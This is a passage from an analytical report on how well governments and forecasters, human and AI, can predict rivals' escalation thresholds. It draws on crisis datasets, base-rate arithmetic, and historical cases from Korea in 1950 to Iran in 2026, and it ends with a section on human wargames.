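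But a crisis that is about to end may not end peacefully. In these data, surrenders, large gains of territory and, to a lesser degree, battles were associated with an early end, while new military alliances and declarations of war were associated with a longer crisis. A government that used the model to look for calming moves might therefore find decisive violence near the top of the list. Douglass and colleagues stress that these are correlations, and that mediation, for example, may come late in a crisis because the crisis is already winding down.

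The test is also easier than real forecasting in two ways. For most crises, the model was trained partly on later ones, which no government at the time could have drawn on. And the people who wrote the narratives knew how each crisis ended when they chose which events to mention. The study reappeared as a chapter of *A Century of International Crisis Behavior* (2026), an open-access volume on the ICB project.

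### Forecasts of deaths in civil wars

Many published conflict forecasts predict something other than escalation in international crises. VIEWS, a system run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, mainly forecasts deaths in civil conflicts. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) belongs to the same field, whose researchers have held an "escalation prediction competition". In this field, escalation usually means that more people die, which can happen without any government crossing a rival's threshold.

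*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) tested language models on predicting, from 60 days of evidence about a conflict, whether deaths over the next 14 days would exceed 130% of the two-week baseline. The main test had 310 cases, 62 each from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. Deaths exceeded the threshold in 21% of cases, so always answering "no" would have been right 79% of the time.

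This happens to be almost exactly the base rate of war in ICB crises, but the two forecasting tasks are otherwise very different. In an ongoing war, a forecaster can see last week's fighting and learn within a fortnight whether the forecast was right. A forecaster facing a crisis between states still at peace has no fighting to extrapolate from, and the same two states may not face a comparable decision again for decades. The wars in four of the five countries in the main test were also mostly internal. Good scores on such tests are therefore evidence that short-term changes in violence are partly predictable, but not evidence about red lines.

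### Rare wars and false alarms

When war is rare, most of a test's alarms are false even if it flags 90% of the crises that become wars and only 10% of the rest. If b is the base rate of war, the share of alarms that are correct is 0.9b/(0.9b + 0.1(1 − b)). The table applies this formula to 100,000 cases.

| Base rate of war | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
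| 21 in 100 | 18,900 | 7,900 | 71% |
| 1 in 20 | 4,500 | 9,500 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 9,990 | 0.9% |

The area under the ROC curve for this test is 0.9 in every row, so a researcher who reported only that figure would hide the difference between a fairly reliable alarm and a nearly worthless one. Accuracy is also misleading, because at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, someone who always predicted peace would be right 99.9% of the time, compared with 90% for the test. For half the test's alarms to be correct at that base rate, false alarms would have to fall from 10% of peaceful cases to about 0.09%.

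Base rates this low are common. About 195 states make almost 19,000 pairs, and hardly any of them fight in a given year. The base rate is also lower when the task is to predict the day a war will start. If a crisis has a 21% chance of becoming a war within 100 days, and the risk is constant, the daily risk is about 0.24%. If the same test ran each morning to predict whether war would begin that day, about 2% of its alarms would be correct. The system could give a useful warning about the crisis as a whole and still be no help in deciding whether to put the air force on alert on a particular night.

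For the most dangerous crises, the base rate itself is uncertain. Suppose a researcher found 20 crises between nuclear-armed great powers, none of which became a major war. Even if these were a fair sample, a true rate of nearly 14% would produce no major war in 20 crises about one time in twenty. The record would be enough to rule out a 50% risk, but not to distinguish 1% from 10%. About 8% of the test's alarms would be correct if the rate were 1%, compared with half if it were 10%.

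### How large a war will become

A leader who knew the exact probability of war would still not know how large the war would be. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) covers 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The median war caused 7,900 battle deaths, while the Second World War caused 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many. The distribution of war sizes is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few wars are vastly larger than the typical one.

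A power law fitted to wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths has an exponent of 1.53. The share of these wars that exceed a given size therefore falls roughly as that size to the power −0.53. About 30% would be at least ten times the minimum size, and about 9% at least a hundred times. Because the exponent is below 2, the fitted curve has no finite average. Finite populations limit how large real wars can be, but the average of past wars is still a poor guide because it depends so much on the few largest.

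The political scientist Bear Braumoeller warned of the same danger in *Only the Dead* (2019), arguing that small wars retain a real chance of growing into enormous ones. Clauset and colleagues examined whether wars become large because they start with intense fighting, last unusually long or intensify along the way, and found that intensification mattered most. They measured it by dividing each year's battle deaths by the previous year's. Each additional year brought roughly a 10% chance that annual deaths would about double and a 1% chance that they would rise tenfold or more. A five-year war has four such year-to-year changes, so the chance of at least one tenfold rise is about 4%.

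Clauset and colleagues found that civil wars tended to become less intense once they had grown very large, but they found no such tendency in wars between states. An interstate war was about as likely to intensify further as to subside, however large it had become. This fits poorly with theories in which fighting reveals private information, because the fighting should then subside as both sides learn. They suggest that commitment problems may play a larger role. Their evidence on interstate wars is thin, though, with only 97 year-to-year changes from 18 wars. Yearly totals also cannot show what happens in the first days after a threshold is crossed, which is the period that matters most in a crisis.

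In one model's forecasts of hypothetical civil wars in China, India, Nigeria and the United States, most of the probability lay between 1,000 and 1,000,000 deaths. A range that wide changes how a government should use a forecast. Suppose 97% of possible wars would kill 10,000 people and 3% would kill 5 million. The average is about 160,000 deaths, and the rare large wars account for 94% of it. A staff that planned only for the typical war would be right about the most likely outcome but would leave out nearly all of the expected deaths.

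### Human and AI forecasters

People who forecast by judgement can use evidence that no dataset contains, such as a minister's tone or a rumour about troop movements. The best of them, often called superforecasters, have a good record on ordinary political questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* summarises a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and others. The study found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could separate events that would happen from those that would not as reliably as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

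A forecasting record is much harder to establish for nuclear war. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, asked nuclear experts and superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert gave about 5%, and the median superforecaster about 1%. If no such catastrophe occurs by 2045, someone who thought in 2024 that the two estimates were equally likely to be right should raise their confidence in the lower one only from 50% to 51%. The superforecasters' success on other questions is a reason to take their estimate seriously, but those questions were about more frequent events.

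AI systems have caught up with good human forecasters quickly. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) is by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen and who had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that professional forecasters were still ahead in February 2026 and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In July, FRI reported that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its evolving question set. This was sooner than Metaculus had projected, although the two comparisons used different questions and different forecasters.

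On 5 September 2026 an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future compares such tournaments to exhibition matches because they are not strict head-to-head tests. With so many competitors, the winner of any one tournament also probably owes something to luck. Still, the Cup and FRI's result are consistent, and by late 2026 there was little basis for claiming that people are generally better than machines at this kind of forecasting.

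Few of the questions that reporters and companies have described bear on escalation thresholds. Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce* gives three examples of Cup questions, none of them about a threshold: whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres, whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers, and how much a barrel of Brent crude would cost. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* mentions forecasts about the reopening of the Strait of Hormuz, which is closer, but a strait can reopen for many reasons unrelated to anyone's threshold. Metaculus lists geopolitics among the subjects of its AI benchmark, along with science, technology and health, but its announcement gives no separate score for military crises, so a system could do very well overall and still be poor at judging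 what a particular government will tolerate.

### Threshold questions are conditional

A government in a crisis needs to know what will happen *if* it makes a certain move, but most tournament questions are only about whether something will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that FRI tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to the author expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind the top superforecasters. The systems have improved quickly, so the old result may understate what they can do now, and FRI is preparing a new test.

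The record of past attacks can also mislead both human and statistical forecasters, because governments choose when to strike and tend to do so when they expect the rival to tolerate it. Suppose that in 50 of 100 crises the rival would fight if attacked. Governments with fairly good intelligence attack in 50 crises, and the rival fights back in 10 of them, so 20% of attacks lead to war. In the 50 crises where governments held back, 40 of the rivals would have fought, so an attack would have led to war 80% of the time. A forecaster who quoted the historical 20% to one of these cautious governments would greatly underestimate the risk of attacking, and could not detect the mistake from the record of attacks.

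ICB data have a similar problem at an earlier stage, since they include only disputes that had already become crises. Iakhnis and James therefore collected 86 "near crises", in which leaders saw a threat and had limited time to respond but did not yet expect military hostilities. Violence had triggered 22% of the near crises, compared with about 47% of the crises. Comparing the two groups can show how confrontations that become crises differ from those that do not, but not how a rival would have responded to a move that nobody made.

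### What may be forecastable

The optimists' case can rest on escalation rates, which are useful even without predicting every government's decision. IGCC reports that crises escalated about 23% of the time when they began with verbal, political or economic acts, and about 19% when they began with non-violent military moves such as mobilisations. A planner who relied only on an escalation ladder, where mobilisation normally ranks above a verbal threat, might have expected the second group to escalate clearly more often. The figures correct that plausible guess, but they don't prove that mobilisation is safe, because states choose their opening moves to suit the situation.

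Some rivalries are much more dangerous than others, and outsiders can identify them. In Iakhnis and James's model, a crisis within a conflict that had already included long wars was 23 percentage points more likely to become a war than one with no such history, when other features were typical. Repeated confrontations between rivals also show which raids, troop movements and threats each side has tolerated. Douglass and colleagues propose comparing an ongoing crisis with the past crises whose events most resemble it. A government could then see how those crises ended, or learn that its own has no close precedent, which would be a reason for caution.

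AI systems could make such comparisons faster and more thorough. Telling the Future estimates that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take the paper's author a week. Developers can also give a system only the information available at some past date and check its forecast against what happened, so they don't have to wait years to score it. This works less well for famous crises, because a language model may have learned from its training text how they ended.

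Short horizons also make forecasting easier. A forecaster who asks on Monday whether war will begin by Friday may see reserves moving, embassies evacuating staff and hospitals near the border clearing beds. But some of these signs appear only after the rival has decided, or nearly decided, to fight, which is too late to learn which move would have provoked it. *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024) studied the opening moves of 300 crises from 1963 to 2019. It points to some evidence that the early stages are the most prone to escalation, because the two sides often do not yet understand each other's red lines. A forecast of the rival's threshold would be most valuable at that stage, but that is also when there is the least evidence to base it on.

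## Historical crises and the misreading of red lines

When archives open, historians can compare what one government believed about its rival's threshold with what the rival's leaders were writing to each other in the same week, which no statistical dataset allows. Archives now cover much of the crises over Korea, Cuba and Vietnam. The evidence on the recent crises in Ukraine, South Asia and Iran is mostly journalism and early scholarship.

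### Korea, 1950

In September 1950, American-led United Nations forces were driving the North Korean army back towards the 38th parallel, the prewar border. China and the United States had no diplomatic relations, so on the night of 2 October the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, sent for the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar. According to the Chinese record, *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950, Wilson Center Digital Archive), Zhou said that if American troops crossed the parallel, China could not stand by and would take charge of the matter. He did not explain what that meant. Panikkar pointed out that the Americans might cross within twelve hours, while his own government would need about eighteen to receive his telegram and act. Zhou replied that this was the Americans' affair.

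The warning that Washington passed on was more specific than the one in the Chinese record. Webb (1950), the acting secretary of state, told American embassies that China would send troops if American forces crossed the 38th parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. Either someone added this distinction as the message was relayed, or the editors of the Chinese record left it out.

American officials disagreed about whether to believe China's 1950 warning against American forces crossing the 38th parallel, according to official papers cited in *(Mis)interpreting Threats* (Ovodenko, 2007). The American ambassador in Moscow called it a ploy. The State Department's Office of Chinese Affairs wrote that it "cannot safely be regarded as a bluff". U. Alexis Johnson, also at the State Department, thought it was probably a bluff but still recommended sending only South Korean troops north to avoid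 the risk. President Truman had already authorised the crossing on 27 September, and American forces crossed on 7 October.

On 12 October the CIA told Truman that full-scale Chinese intervention was "not probable in 1950" unless the Soviet Union had decided on global war. Five years later a secret study by the agency's historical staff, CIA (1955), reviewed this and other estimates and concluded that analysts had been right about China's ability to intervene but wrong about its intentions. The analysts had assumed that Moscow would make the decision and that fear of a general war would deter it. When the landing at Inchon, the crossing of the parallel and the arrival of UN troops at the Yalu river on China's border each brought no response, they appear to have assumed that China would not intervene at all.

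Documents from Soviet archives make the CIA's estimate of 12 October look less foolish. On 2 October Mao Zedong told Stalin that he had originally planned to send several divisions if the enemy crossed the parallel, but now thought it better to "show patience". The change surprised Roshchin (1950), the Soviet ambassador who forwarded the message. Mao feared that his poorly equipped troops might have to retreat, and that a war with the United States could draw in the Soviet Union and ruin China's reconstruction. He added that his colleagues had not made a final decision. On 12 October, the same day as the estimate, Roshchin forwarded another message in which Mao said he had ordered his forces to stop carrying out the plan to enter Korea. Roshchin reported that Mao changed his mind the next day and said that nine divisions would go.

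| October 1950 | In Beijing | On the American side |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | Mao tells Stalin he would rather hold his troops back; Zhou warns Panikkar | South Korean troops are already north of the parallel |
| 7 | Mao has not yet committed his troops | American forces cross the parallel |
| 12 | Mao reports that he has halted the plan to enter Korea | The CIA calls full-scale intervention "not probable" |
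| 13–15 | Mao says that nine divisions will go | MacArthur tells Truman there is little chance of a large Chinese intervention |

The sequence of events is not completely certain. *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950* (Rose, 2001) dates Mao's telegram telling Stalin that China would intervene to 2 October, and the official decision by the Communist Party's Central Committee to three days later. Rose's account of the telegram matches a version that the Chinese government had published. According to The Moscow Times, the scholar Alexandre Mansourov thought the Chinese version was probably unreliable, unsent or misdated. Mao also wanted weapons and air cover from Stalin, so some of his reluctance to intervene may have been bargaining.

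If the Russian documents are accurate, the CIA's analysts could have read Mao's telegrams on 12 October and still made the wrong forecast. They had less excuse by 1 November, when the agency knew that at least 15,000 Chinese soldiers were in North Korea but thought China mainly wanted to protect a strip of land and the hydroelectric plants along the Yalu. On 24 November it expected China to hold its ground and build up its forces. Two days later the Chinese attacked, and within about a month they had driven the UN army back across the 38th parallel.

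The historical staff identified two reasons why analysts were slow to change their minds. All the American intelligence agencies had endorsed the estimate of 12 October, so the CIA could not easily contradict it without a formal revision. The analysts had also failed to imagine the form that intervention would take. They thought China would have to choose between minor help and a world war, but it sent regular armies and called them volunteers. Both sides accepted this fiction, which helped keep a large war in Korea from becoming a world war.

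### Cuba, 1962

In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States drew the red line. President Kennedy publicly warned against placing offensive missiles in Cuba in September 1962, but the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had decided to send them months earlier and the shipments were under way. American intelligence estimated that month that Khrushchev was unlikely to send them because doing so would break with past Soviet practice. After a U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites in October, Kennedy imposed a naval blockade. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a private one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

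Kennedy's advisers may also have misunderstood why the Soviets put the missiles in Cuba. The National Security Archive, a research group that obtains secret government records, released files on Operation Mongoose, a covert American campaign against Cuba. The files supported the Soviet claim that the missiles were mainly meant to protect the island from invasion. That motive matters for predicting a rival's reaction, because a leader who already fears an invasion may take a threat to invade as proof that he was right. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argued in *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994) that American efforts to deter Khrushchev had helped to provoke him.

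American intelligence also never detected the Soviet nuclear warheads that were in Cuba from 4 October to 1 December 1962, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). They included warheads for tactical weapons, which Soviet troops could have used against an invading army. The National Security Archive recounts that many American participants learned of these only in January 1992, when Anatoly Gribkov, the general who had planned the deployment, described them at a conference in Havana. Norris (2012) reports that Soviet crews loaded the tactical weapons onto a ship only on 30 November, weeks after the public crisis ended. Anyone in Washington who estimated in October how Moscow would respond to an invasion would therefore have left out the weapons most likely to turn it into a nuclear war.

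Several of the most dangerous events happened on 27 October, without an order from either leader. Soviet and Cuban troops shot down a U-2 because they feared it might find nuclear cruise missiles near the American base at Guantánamo Bay, according to the National Security Archive (2010). Kennedy's advisers had agreed beforehand that the United States would respond to such an attack by destroying the missile battery responsible, but Kennedy decided to wait. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace the same day. In a letter to Kennedy, Khrushchev suggested that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken it for a nuclear bomber.

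That day the US Navy also dropped small depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The submarine was carrying a nuclear torpedo. Soviet crews were enduring extreme heat and failing equipment (National Security Archive, 2012). The brigade's chief of staff, Vasily Arkhipov, was on board and helped to keep Captain Savitsky from launching a nuclear attack, according to the National Security Archive (2022). Arkhipov's only public account dates from 1997, so the details rest on memories 35 years old. The wider danger is well documented. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that on 31 October the Navy forced up another submarine without knowing that it, too, had a nuclear torpedo.

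An accurate forecast of what Khrushchev would tolerate would have helped little here, because the captain of that submarine could not easily reach Moscow and might have made the decision for him.

### Vietnam from 1965

American leaders remembered Korea when they went to war in Vietnam. From 1965 they bombed North Vietnam and sent a large army to the South, but they did not invade the North. China never sent its armies against American ground troops as it had in 1950.

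Beijing tried to make its position clear to Washington through intermediaries. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Discussion between Zhou Enlai, Nguyen Van Hieu and Nguyen Thi Binh* (1965), Zhou describes four sentences he had asked Pakistan's president, Ayub Khan, to deliver in Washington. The first promised that China would never start a war with the United States. Others warned that China was prepared and that a war, once begun, would have no boundaries. President Johnson then postponed Ayub's visit, and Chinese officials had to use other messengers, including a British diplomat in Beijing.

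*Sino-American Relations and the Vietnam War, 1964–66* argues that the two governments, both afraid of fighting each other, reached a tacit understanding to limit their involvement, mainly through subtle public signals and quite possibly through confidential messages. Of these cases, this one best supports the view that governments can learn each other's thresholds, because both sides sent messages and the Korean War had shown that China might act on its warnings.

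The accuracy of the American estimate is harder to judge because the United States never invaded the North, so nobody knows whether an invasion would have brought China in. Washington may have judged the threshold correctly or stopped well short of it. Even a Chinese plan to intervene would not settle the question, since Mao had such a plan in 1950 and still hesitated when it was time to act.

China sent hundreds of thousands of air-defence and logistics troops to North Vietnam during the war, according to research that Shao and Zhang summarise. Chinese gunners shot at American aircraft, but both governments chose not to treat this as a war between them. Whether a forecast that "China will stay out" was right would therefore depend on how "stay out" was defined.

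### Ukraine from 2022

In September 2022, while Russian forces were losing ground in Ukraine, President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would use all its weapons to defend its territorial integrity, and added, "This is not a bluff" (CNN, 2022). He then annexed four Ukrainian regions, including Kherson, even as Ukrainian troops were recapturing parts of the territory (The Conversation). If Putin's statement covered the annexed land, Ukraine was about to cross a nuclear red line by retaking its own towns.

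ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine* summarises the journalist Bob Woodward's account, in which the American estimate of the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons rose from 5% to 10% and then, in late September, to 50%. President Biden told his national security adviser to warn the Russians how the United States would respond, and sent Putin a message about "catastrophic consequences". In public, officials were calmer, and at the end of September they considered nuclear use unlikely, according to KSL's *US believes it's unlikely Putin will use a nuclear weapon*. About a week later, Biden told donors that the risk of "Armageddon" was the highest since 1962, as The New Daily (2022) reported.

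Ukrinform's *U.S. prepared for potential Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine in late 2022* reports that officials considered the loss of Kherson a "potential trigger" for nuclear use. Russia withdrew from the city in November without using nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *Russian Officials Talk Nuclear War, U.S. Intelligence Says* covers the withdrawal and American intelligence reports that Russian officials had discussed nuclear war.

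This one outcome does not prove the 50% estimate wrong. Someone who had thought the 5% and 50% estimates equally likely to be right should now give the higher one about a one-in-three chance of being right. Even that may be too low, because Biden acted on the estimate. If his warnings changed Putin's mind, 50% could have been right when analysts produced it.

It is also unclear what the 50% referred to. Kühn (2026), in *What We Know And What We Don't Know About The Fall Crisis*, describes the estimate as "fifty percent or higher" and says that scholars have hardly studied the episode. Some reporting in 2024 tied the figure to a scenario in which Ukrainian forces broke through Russian lines and threatened to retake Crimea. That forecast would be much less alarming, because if such a breakthrough had a 10% chance of happening, it would have added only five percentage points to the overall risk.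 The Russian archives are closed, so historians cannot yet say how seriously Putin considered using a nuclear weapon.

Ukraine and its allies have since crossed other lines that Russian officials had drawn. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops seized undisputed Russian territory in the Kursk region. That November Ukraine fired American missiles at targets inside Russia, and Russia replied by launching a new type of ballistic missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the city of Dnipro. The evidence shows only that those actions, at those times and in that order, did not lead Russia to use nuclear weapons. It does not show that all of Russia's red lines were bluffs, as some commentators infer, or what would have happened if Ukraine had taken all of those actions in September 2022.

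### India and Pakistan, May 2025

*India–Pakistan conflict tests the limits of nuclear deterrence*, published in Pearls and Irritations, traces how India has tested Pakistan's limits. During the Kargil conflict of 1999, India kept its response on its own side of divided Kashmir. In 2016 it struck suspected militant bases on the Pakistani side, and in 2019 it hit a site at Balakot, just inside Pakistan proper. In May 2025, after gunmen killed tourists at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, India attacked targets in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland. Gunmen had killed far more people in Mumbai in 2008, but India did not respond with missiles then.

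Pakistan had announced part of its likely response. After Balakot, General Khalid Kidwai, an adviser to the body that controls its nuclear weapons, described a policy of "quid pro quo plus", under which Pakistan would respond to even a limited Indian attack. Stratheia cites his statement in an article strongly critical of India. Pakistan was much vaguer about when it would use nuclear weapons. The Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta* contrasts India's promise not to use nuclear weapons first with Pakistan's "full-spectrum" posture, which is meant to deter threats at every level of conflict.

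Pakistan did retaliate, and the two countries exchanged air, missile and drone strikes for four days before a ceasefire. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (2026) calls it their most severe military confrontation since the 1971 war. BASIC also concludes that perceptions drove the escalation more than objective conditions did. According to South Asian Voices (2025), both governments believe their crises will not become nuclear. That belief has been correct so far, but India's wider strikes in 2025 fit the stability–instability paradox.

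The Wire takes a more favourable view, citing the lack of nuclear threats in 2025 as evidence that both countries have recognised how much room they have to fight without nuclear weapons. This may be true, but if the crises of 2016, 2019 and 2025 had each carried a 10% risk of nuclear use, there would still have been a 73% chance of getting through all three without it.

What a state should learn from gradual probing also depends on what it assumes about its rival. Suppose a state has ten increasingly severe moves available, and its rival will fight at exactly one of them, with each equally likely. The first move carries a 10% risk. If the rival tolerates the first five, the sixth carries a 20% risk, because only five possible thresholds remain. Suppose instead there is an even chance that the rival is bluffing and will never fight, and that if it isn't bluffing, each move carries a 10% risk.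 The first move then carries a 5% risk, and the sixth only 3.7% if the rival tolerates the first five. The rival's tolerance of five moves therefore raises the estimated risk under the first assumption and lowers it under the second, but it does not show which assumption is right.

A rival tested by one raid may also conclude that it must respond more forcefully to the next, as Pakistan's policy after Balakot implies. Dawn's *Crisis brakes* warns that after a stalemate both sides are likely to draw the wrong lessons, because they focus on where deterrence held and ignore where it failed.

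Much about the four days is still uncertain. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* calls itself only a "first rough draft of history", and the conflict does not yet have an agreed name. Neither country has opened the records that would show how close Pakistan's leaders thought they were to their nuclear threshold.

### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Iran had threatened for two decades to close the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes. In mid-February 2026 its Revolutionary Guard held live-fire drills there called "Smart Control of the Strait of Hormuz". A New York Times investigation carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Trump administration largely ignored this warning. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran effectively closed the strait.

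Unnamed officials told CNN that the Pentagon and the National Security Council had significantly underestimated Iran's willingness to close the Strait of Hormuz, according to Newsfirst's *Trump Administration Underestimated Iran War's Impact* (2026). Reader Supported News' *Why Trump Didn't Plan for the Strait of Hormuz* adds that officials reportedly said in classified briefings that they had assumed closing the strait would hurt Iran more than the United States. Even if this was true, Iran could still have had reason to close it, because a government that expects to be overthrown may accept heavy losses if it thinks its enemy will tire first.

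Experience from the previous year may have contributed to the mistake. In June 2025 Iran fought a twelve-day war with Israel, which the United States joined by bombing Iranian nuclear sites. That war was an unusually close precedent, with the same countries, many of the same weapons and a gap of only eight months. But The Nightly's *How Donald Trump and his advisers miscalculated Iran’s response to war* notes that Iran responded far more aggressively in 2026. It struck hotels, desalination plants and energy sites across the region, according to The Soufan Center (2026). Iran's old threshold was a poor guide because the stakes had changed. The Irish Times' *How the Trump administration miscalculated Iran’s ability to respond to US-Israeli attacks* (2026) explains that the government in Tehran saw the new war as a threat to its existence.

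American planners had foreseen the danger. The Council on Foreign Relations writes that planning for a conflict with Iran had always accounted for events like those in the strait, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said, "We planned for it." RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* accepts that the administration had considered the risk, but concludes that, if press reports are right, political leaders played it down because they expected overwhelming force to succeed. If so, a better forecast would have changed little unless someone had also persuaded the president to take it seriously.

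A ceasefire in early April did not end the uncertainty. Daily Sabah's *US intelligence says Iran can withstand Hormuz blockade for months* reports that the United States blockaded Iranian ports on 13 April. A new disagreement followed about how long Iran could hold out. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one American official thought Iran could endure far more than even the CIA estimated. A later deal also collapsed, and the Council on Foreign Relations describes renewed American bombing and another blockade.

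Each side was also forming beliefs about the other's limits. CSIS's *Iran’s Strait of Hormuz Gambit and the Limits of U.S. Military Power* argues that Iranian leaders have reason to prolong the confrontation if they expect Washington to look for a way out, and that American bluffs would teach them to ignore American red lines. The war may also have changed what Iran will attempt next time. Hilotin's *War has changed the Gulf* describes American assessments that Iran can now effectively close the strait whenever it chooses. Until Iranian records become available, nobody outside Tehran can say when Iran's leaders decided to close the strait or whether they would have done so after a smaller attack.

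### Sources of error

*Psychology and Deterrence* (1985), by Robert Jervis, Lebow and Stein, distinguished errors caused by the ordinary limits of reasoning from those caused by wishes and needs. Jervis emphasised that people fit new evidence to what they already believe. This is often sensible, since ambiguous evidence means little without some prior belief, but it makes mistaken beliefs hard to correct. Lebow put more weight on leaders who need a policy to succeed and therefore find reasons to dismiss signs that it will fail.

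Mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival reasons as you do, is an ordinary error. In 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said it would be "sheer madness" for China to intervene in Korea. Ovodenko shows that many officials expected Chinese leaders to make the same calculation they did. China had a weak air force and its cities were exposed to bombing. The best moment to intervene seemed to have passed, since UN troops were no longer trapped around the port of Pusan.

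Mao's telegrams suggest that American officials judged China's military chances quite well but misjudged how much its leaders cared about the border. Mao also thought that his troops were badly equipped and might lose. But he saw more danger in doing nothing than the Americans did, because he believed that American troops on the Yalu would be a constant threat to north-east China. In the terms of bargaining theory, American officials had a reasonable estimate of the probability of victory but not of their rival's resolve.

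American officials also assumed that Beijing understood their intentions. Acheson and others repeatedly said in public that the United States had no designs on China. Meanwhile, the US Navy had moved into the Taiwan Strait, American aircraft had bombed places in Manchuria, apparently by accident, and the aim of the war had grown from defending South Korea to unifying the peninsula. Chinese leaders judged the United States by these actions. Ovodenko cites Lebow's point that Chinese leaders did not understand how Washington saw the war either.

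Korea also tests the argument that leaders see what they need to see. If commitment to a policy makes officials less receptive to warnings, their concern about China should have fallen as they became more committed to unifying Korea. Ovodenko found that it instead grew among senior officials, including Truman and Acheson, between mid-September and mid-October, though not enough to change the policy. Wishful thinking may still have affected how much evidence they demanded before they would stop. Iran in 2026 looks like a stronger example, although the evidence so far comes mainly from officials speaking anonymously after the event.

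Discounting a warning can be rational. Suppose an analyst in September 1950 thought there was a 20% chance that China would fight. Suppose also that China would issue a warning 90% of the time if it meant to fight and 60% of the time if it did not. Hearing the warning should then raise the analyst's estimate only to about 27%, which the CIA could still fairly call "not probable." But a 27% chance of war with China might be far too high to accept for the sake of unifying Korea, which is why Johnson's advice was sensible even though he thought Zhou was probably bluffing. The CIA did not give Truman a number to weigh against the consequences of such a war.

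Forecasters also have trouble when leaders have not settled their own thresholds. Mao reversed himself twice in about two weeks, and Kennedy set aside a response that his advisers had already agreed on, so an estimate of either man's threshold would have held only for the time it was made. Horovitz and Stolze (2023), in *Nuclear rhetoric and escalation management in Russia’s war against Ukraine*, describe a similar shift in Russian officials' statements in 2022, from drawing red lines in March to losing momentum in April and retreating to official doctrine in May. Changes in rhetoric do not prove that the real threshold moved, but a government relying on the March statements would soon have been using outdated information.

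### The limits of case histories

Famous cases make forecasters look less accurate than they are. Suppose governments dismiss 100 warnings over a century, and 90 turn out to be empty. Historians who study only the ten that led to war will find a dismissed warning every time. They may conclude that intelligence agencies are bad at reading threats, although the agencies were right 90% of the time. Even with that accuracy, the ten mistakes may have done more harm than the 90 correct judgements prevented.

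Hindsight distorts the picture further. The CIA's historical staff reviewed some 40 intelligence reports from 1950 and found it astonishing that analysts had held on so long to wrong conclusions, but admitted that it had the benefit of knowing what happened. The same analysts were also worrying that year about Communist attacks on Taiwan, Japan and Indochina. Some reports of Chinese plans came from anti-Communist sources with an obvious interest in a wider war. One such report in early October correctly gave fear for China's security as a reason to intervene, but others claimed that China had already intervened. An analyst who believed every alarming report would have predicted several invasions that didn't happen before correctly predicting one.

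The surviving evidence has biases. Governments choose which documents to release, as the two versions of Mao's telegram show, and participants tell their stories decades later. Historians still disagree about how much Soviet leaders feared an attack during the war scare of 1983. For Ukraine and Iran, much of the evidence comes from American officials who had reasons to show that they had managed a danger well or warned of one that others ignored.

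A fairer test would begin with every threat a government made over some period, including the many that nobody remembers. Researchers would then compare what the rival's analysts predicted at the time with what happened. Horovitz and Stolze's chronology could be a starting point for studying Russia, because it records nuclear signals month by month, whether or not anything came of them. Researchers would still need the estimates Western governments made in response, most of which remain secret.

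## Wargames with human players

Archives can show how a rival responded to a government's moves in a crisis such as that of October 1962, but nobody can rerun the crisis to test different moves. A wargame is the closest substitute. People play the governments in an invented crisis, choose their moves and face the consequences. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that strategists have long relied on games because there have been no nuclear wars between states to study.

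### How a game runs

The Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report* covers a four-day Pentagon game about Vietnam in April 1964. The game had three teams of about 15 people each and two rounds of moves. In such games, a control team describes a crisis, and each side discusses it and writes down its orders. The umpires then decide what happens and present the new situation. SIGMA I-64 used "free adjudication", in which umpires rely on their own judgement instead of fixed rules. A critique followed the last move. Panda and Reddie consider such discussions essential, because a game played only once or twice is useful mainly for showing how and why the players made their decisions.

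SIGMA I-64 was an exploratory game. Organisers almost never repeat such games with the same scenario and starting conditions, according to *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya et al., 2022). If a team uses a nuclear weapon in such a game, nobody can tell whether the scenario, an umpire's ruling or one persuasive player was responsible.

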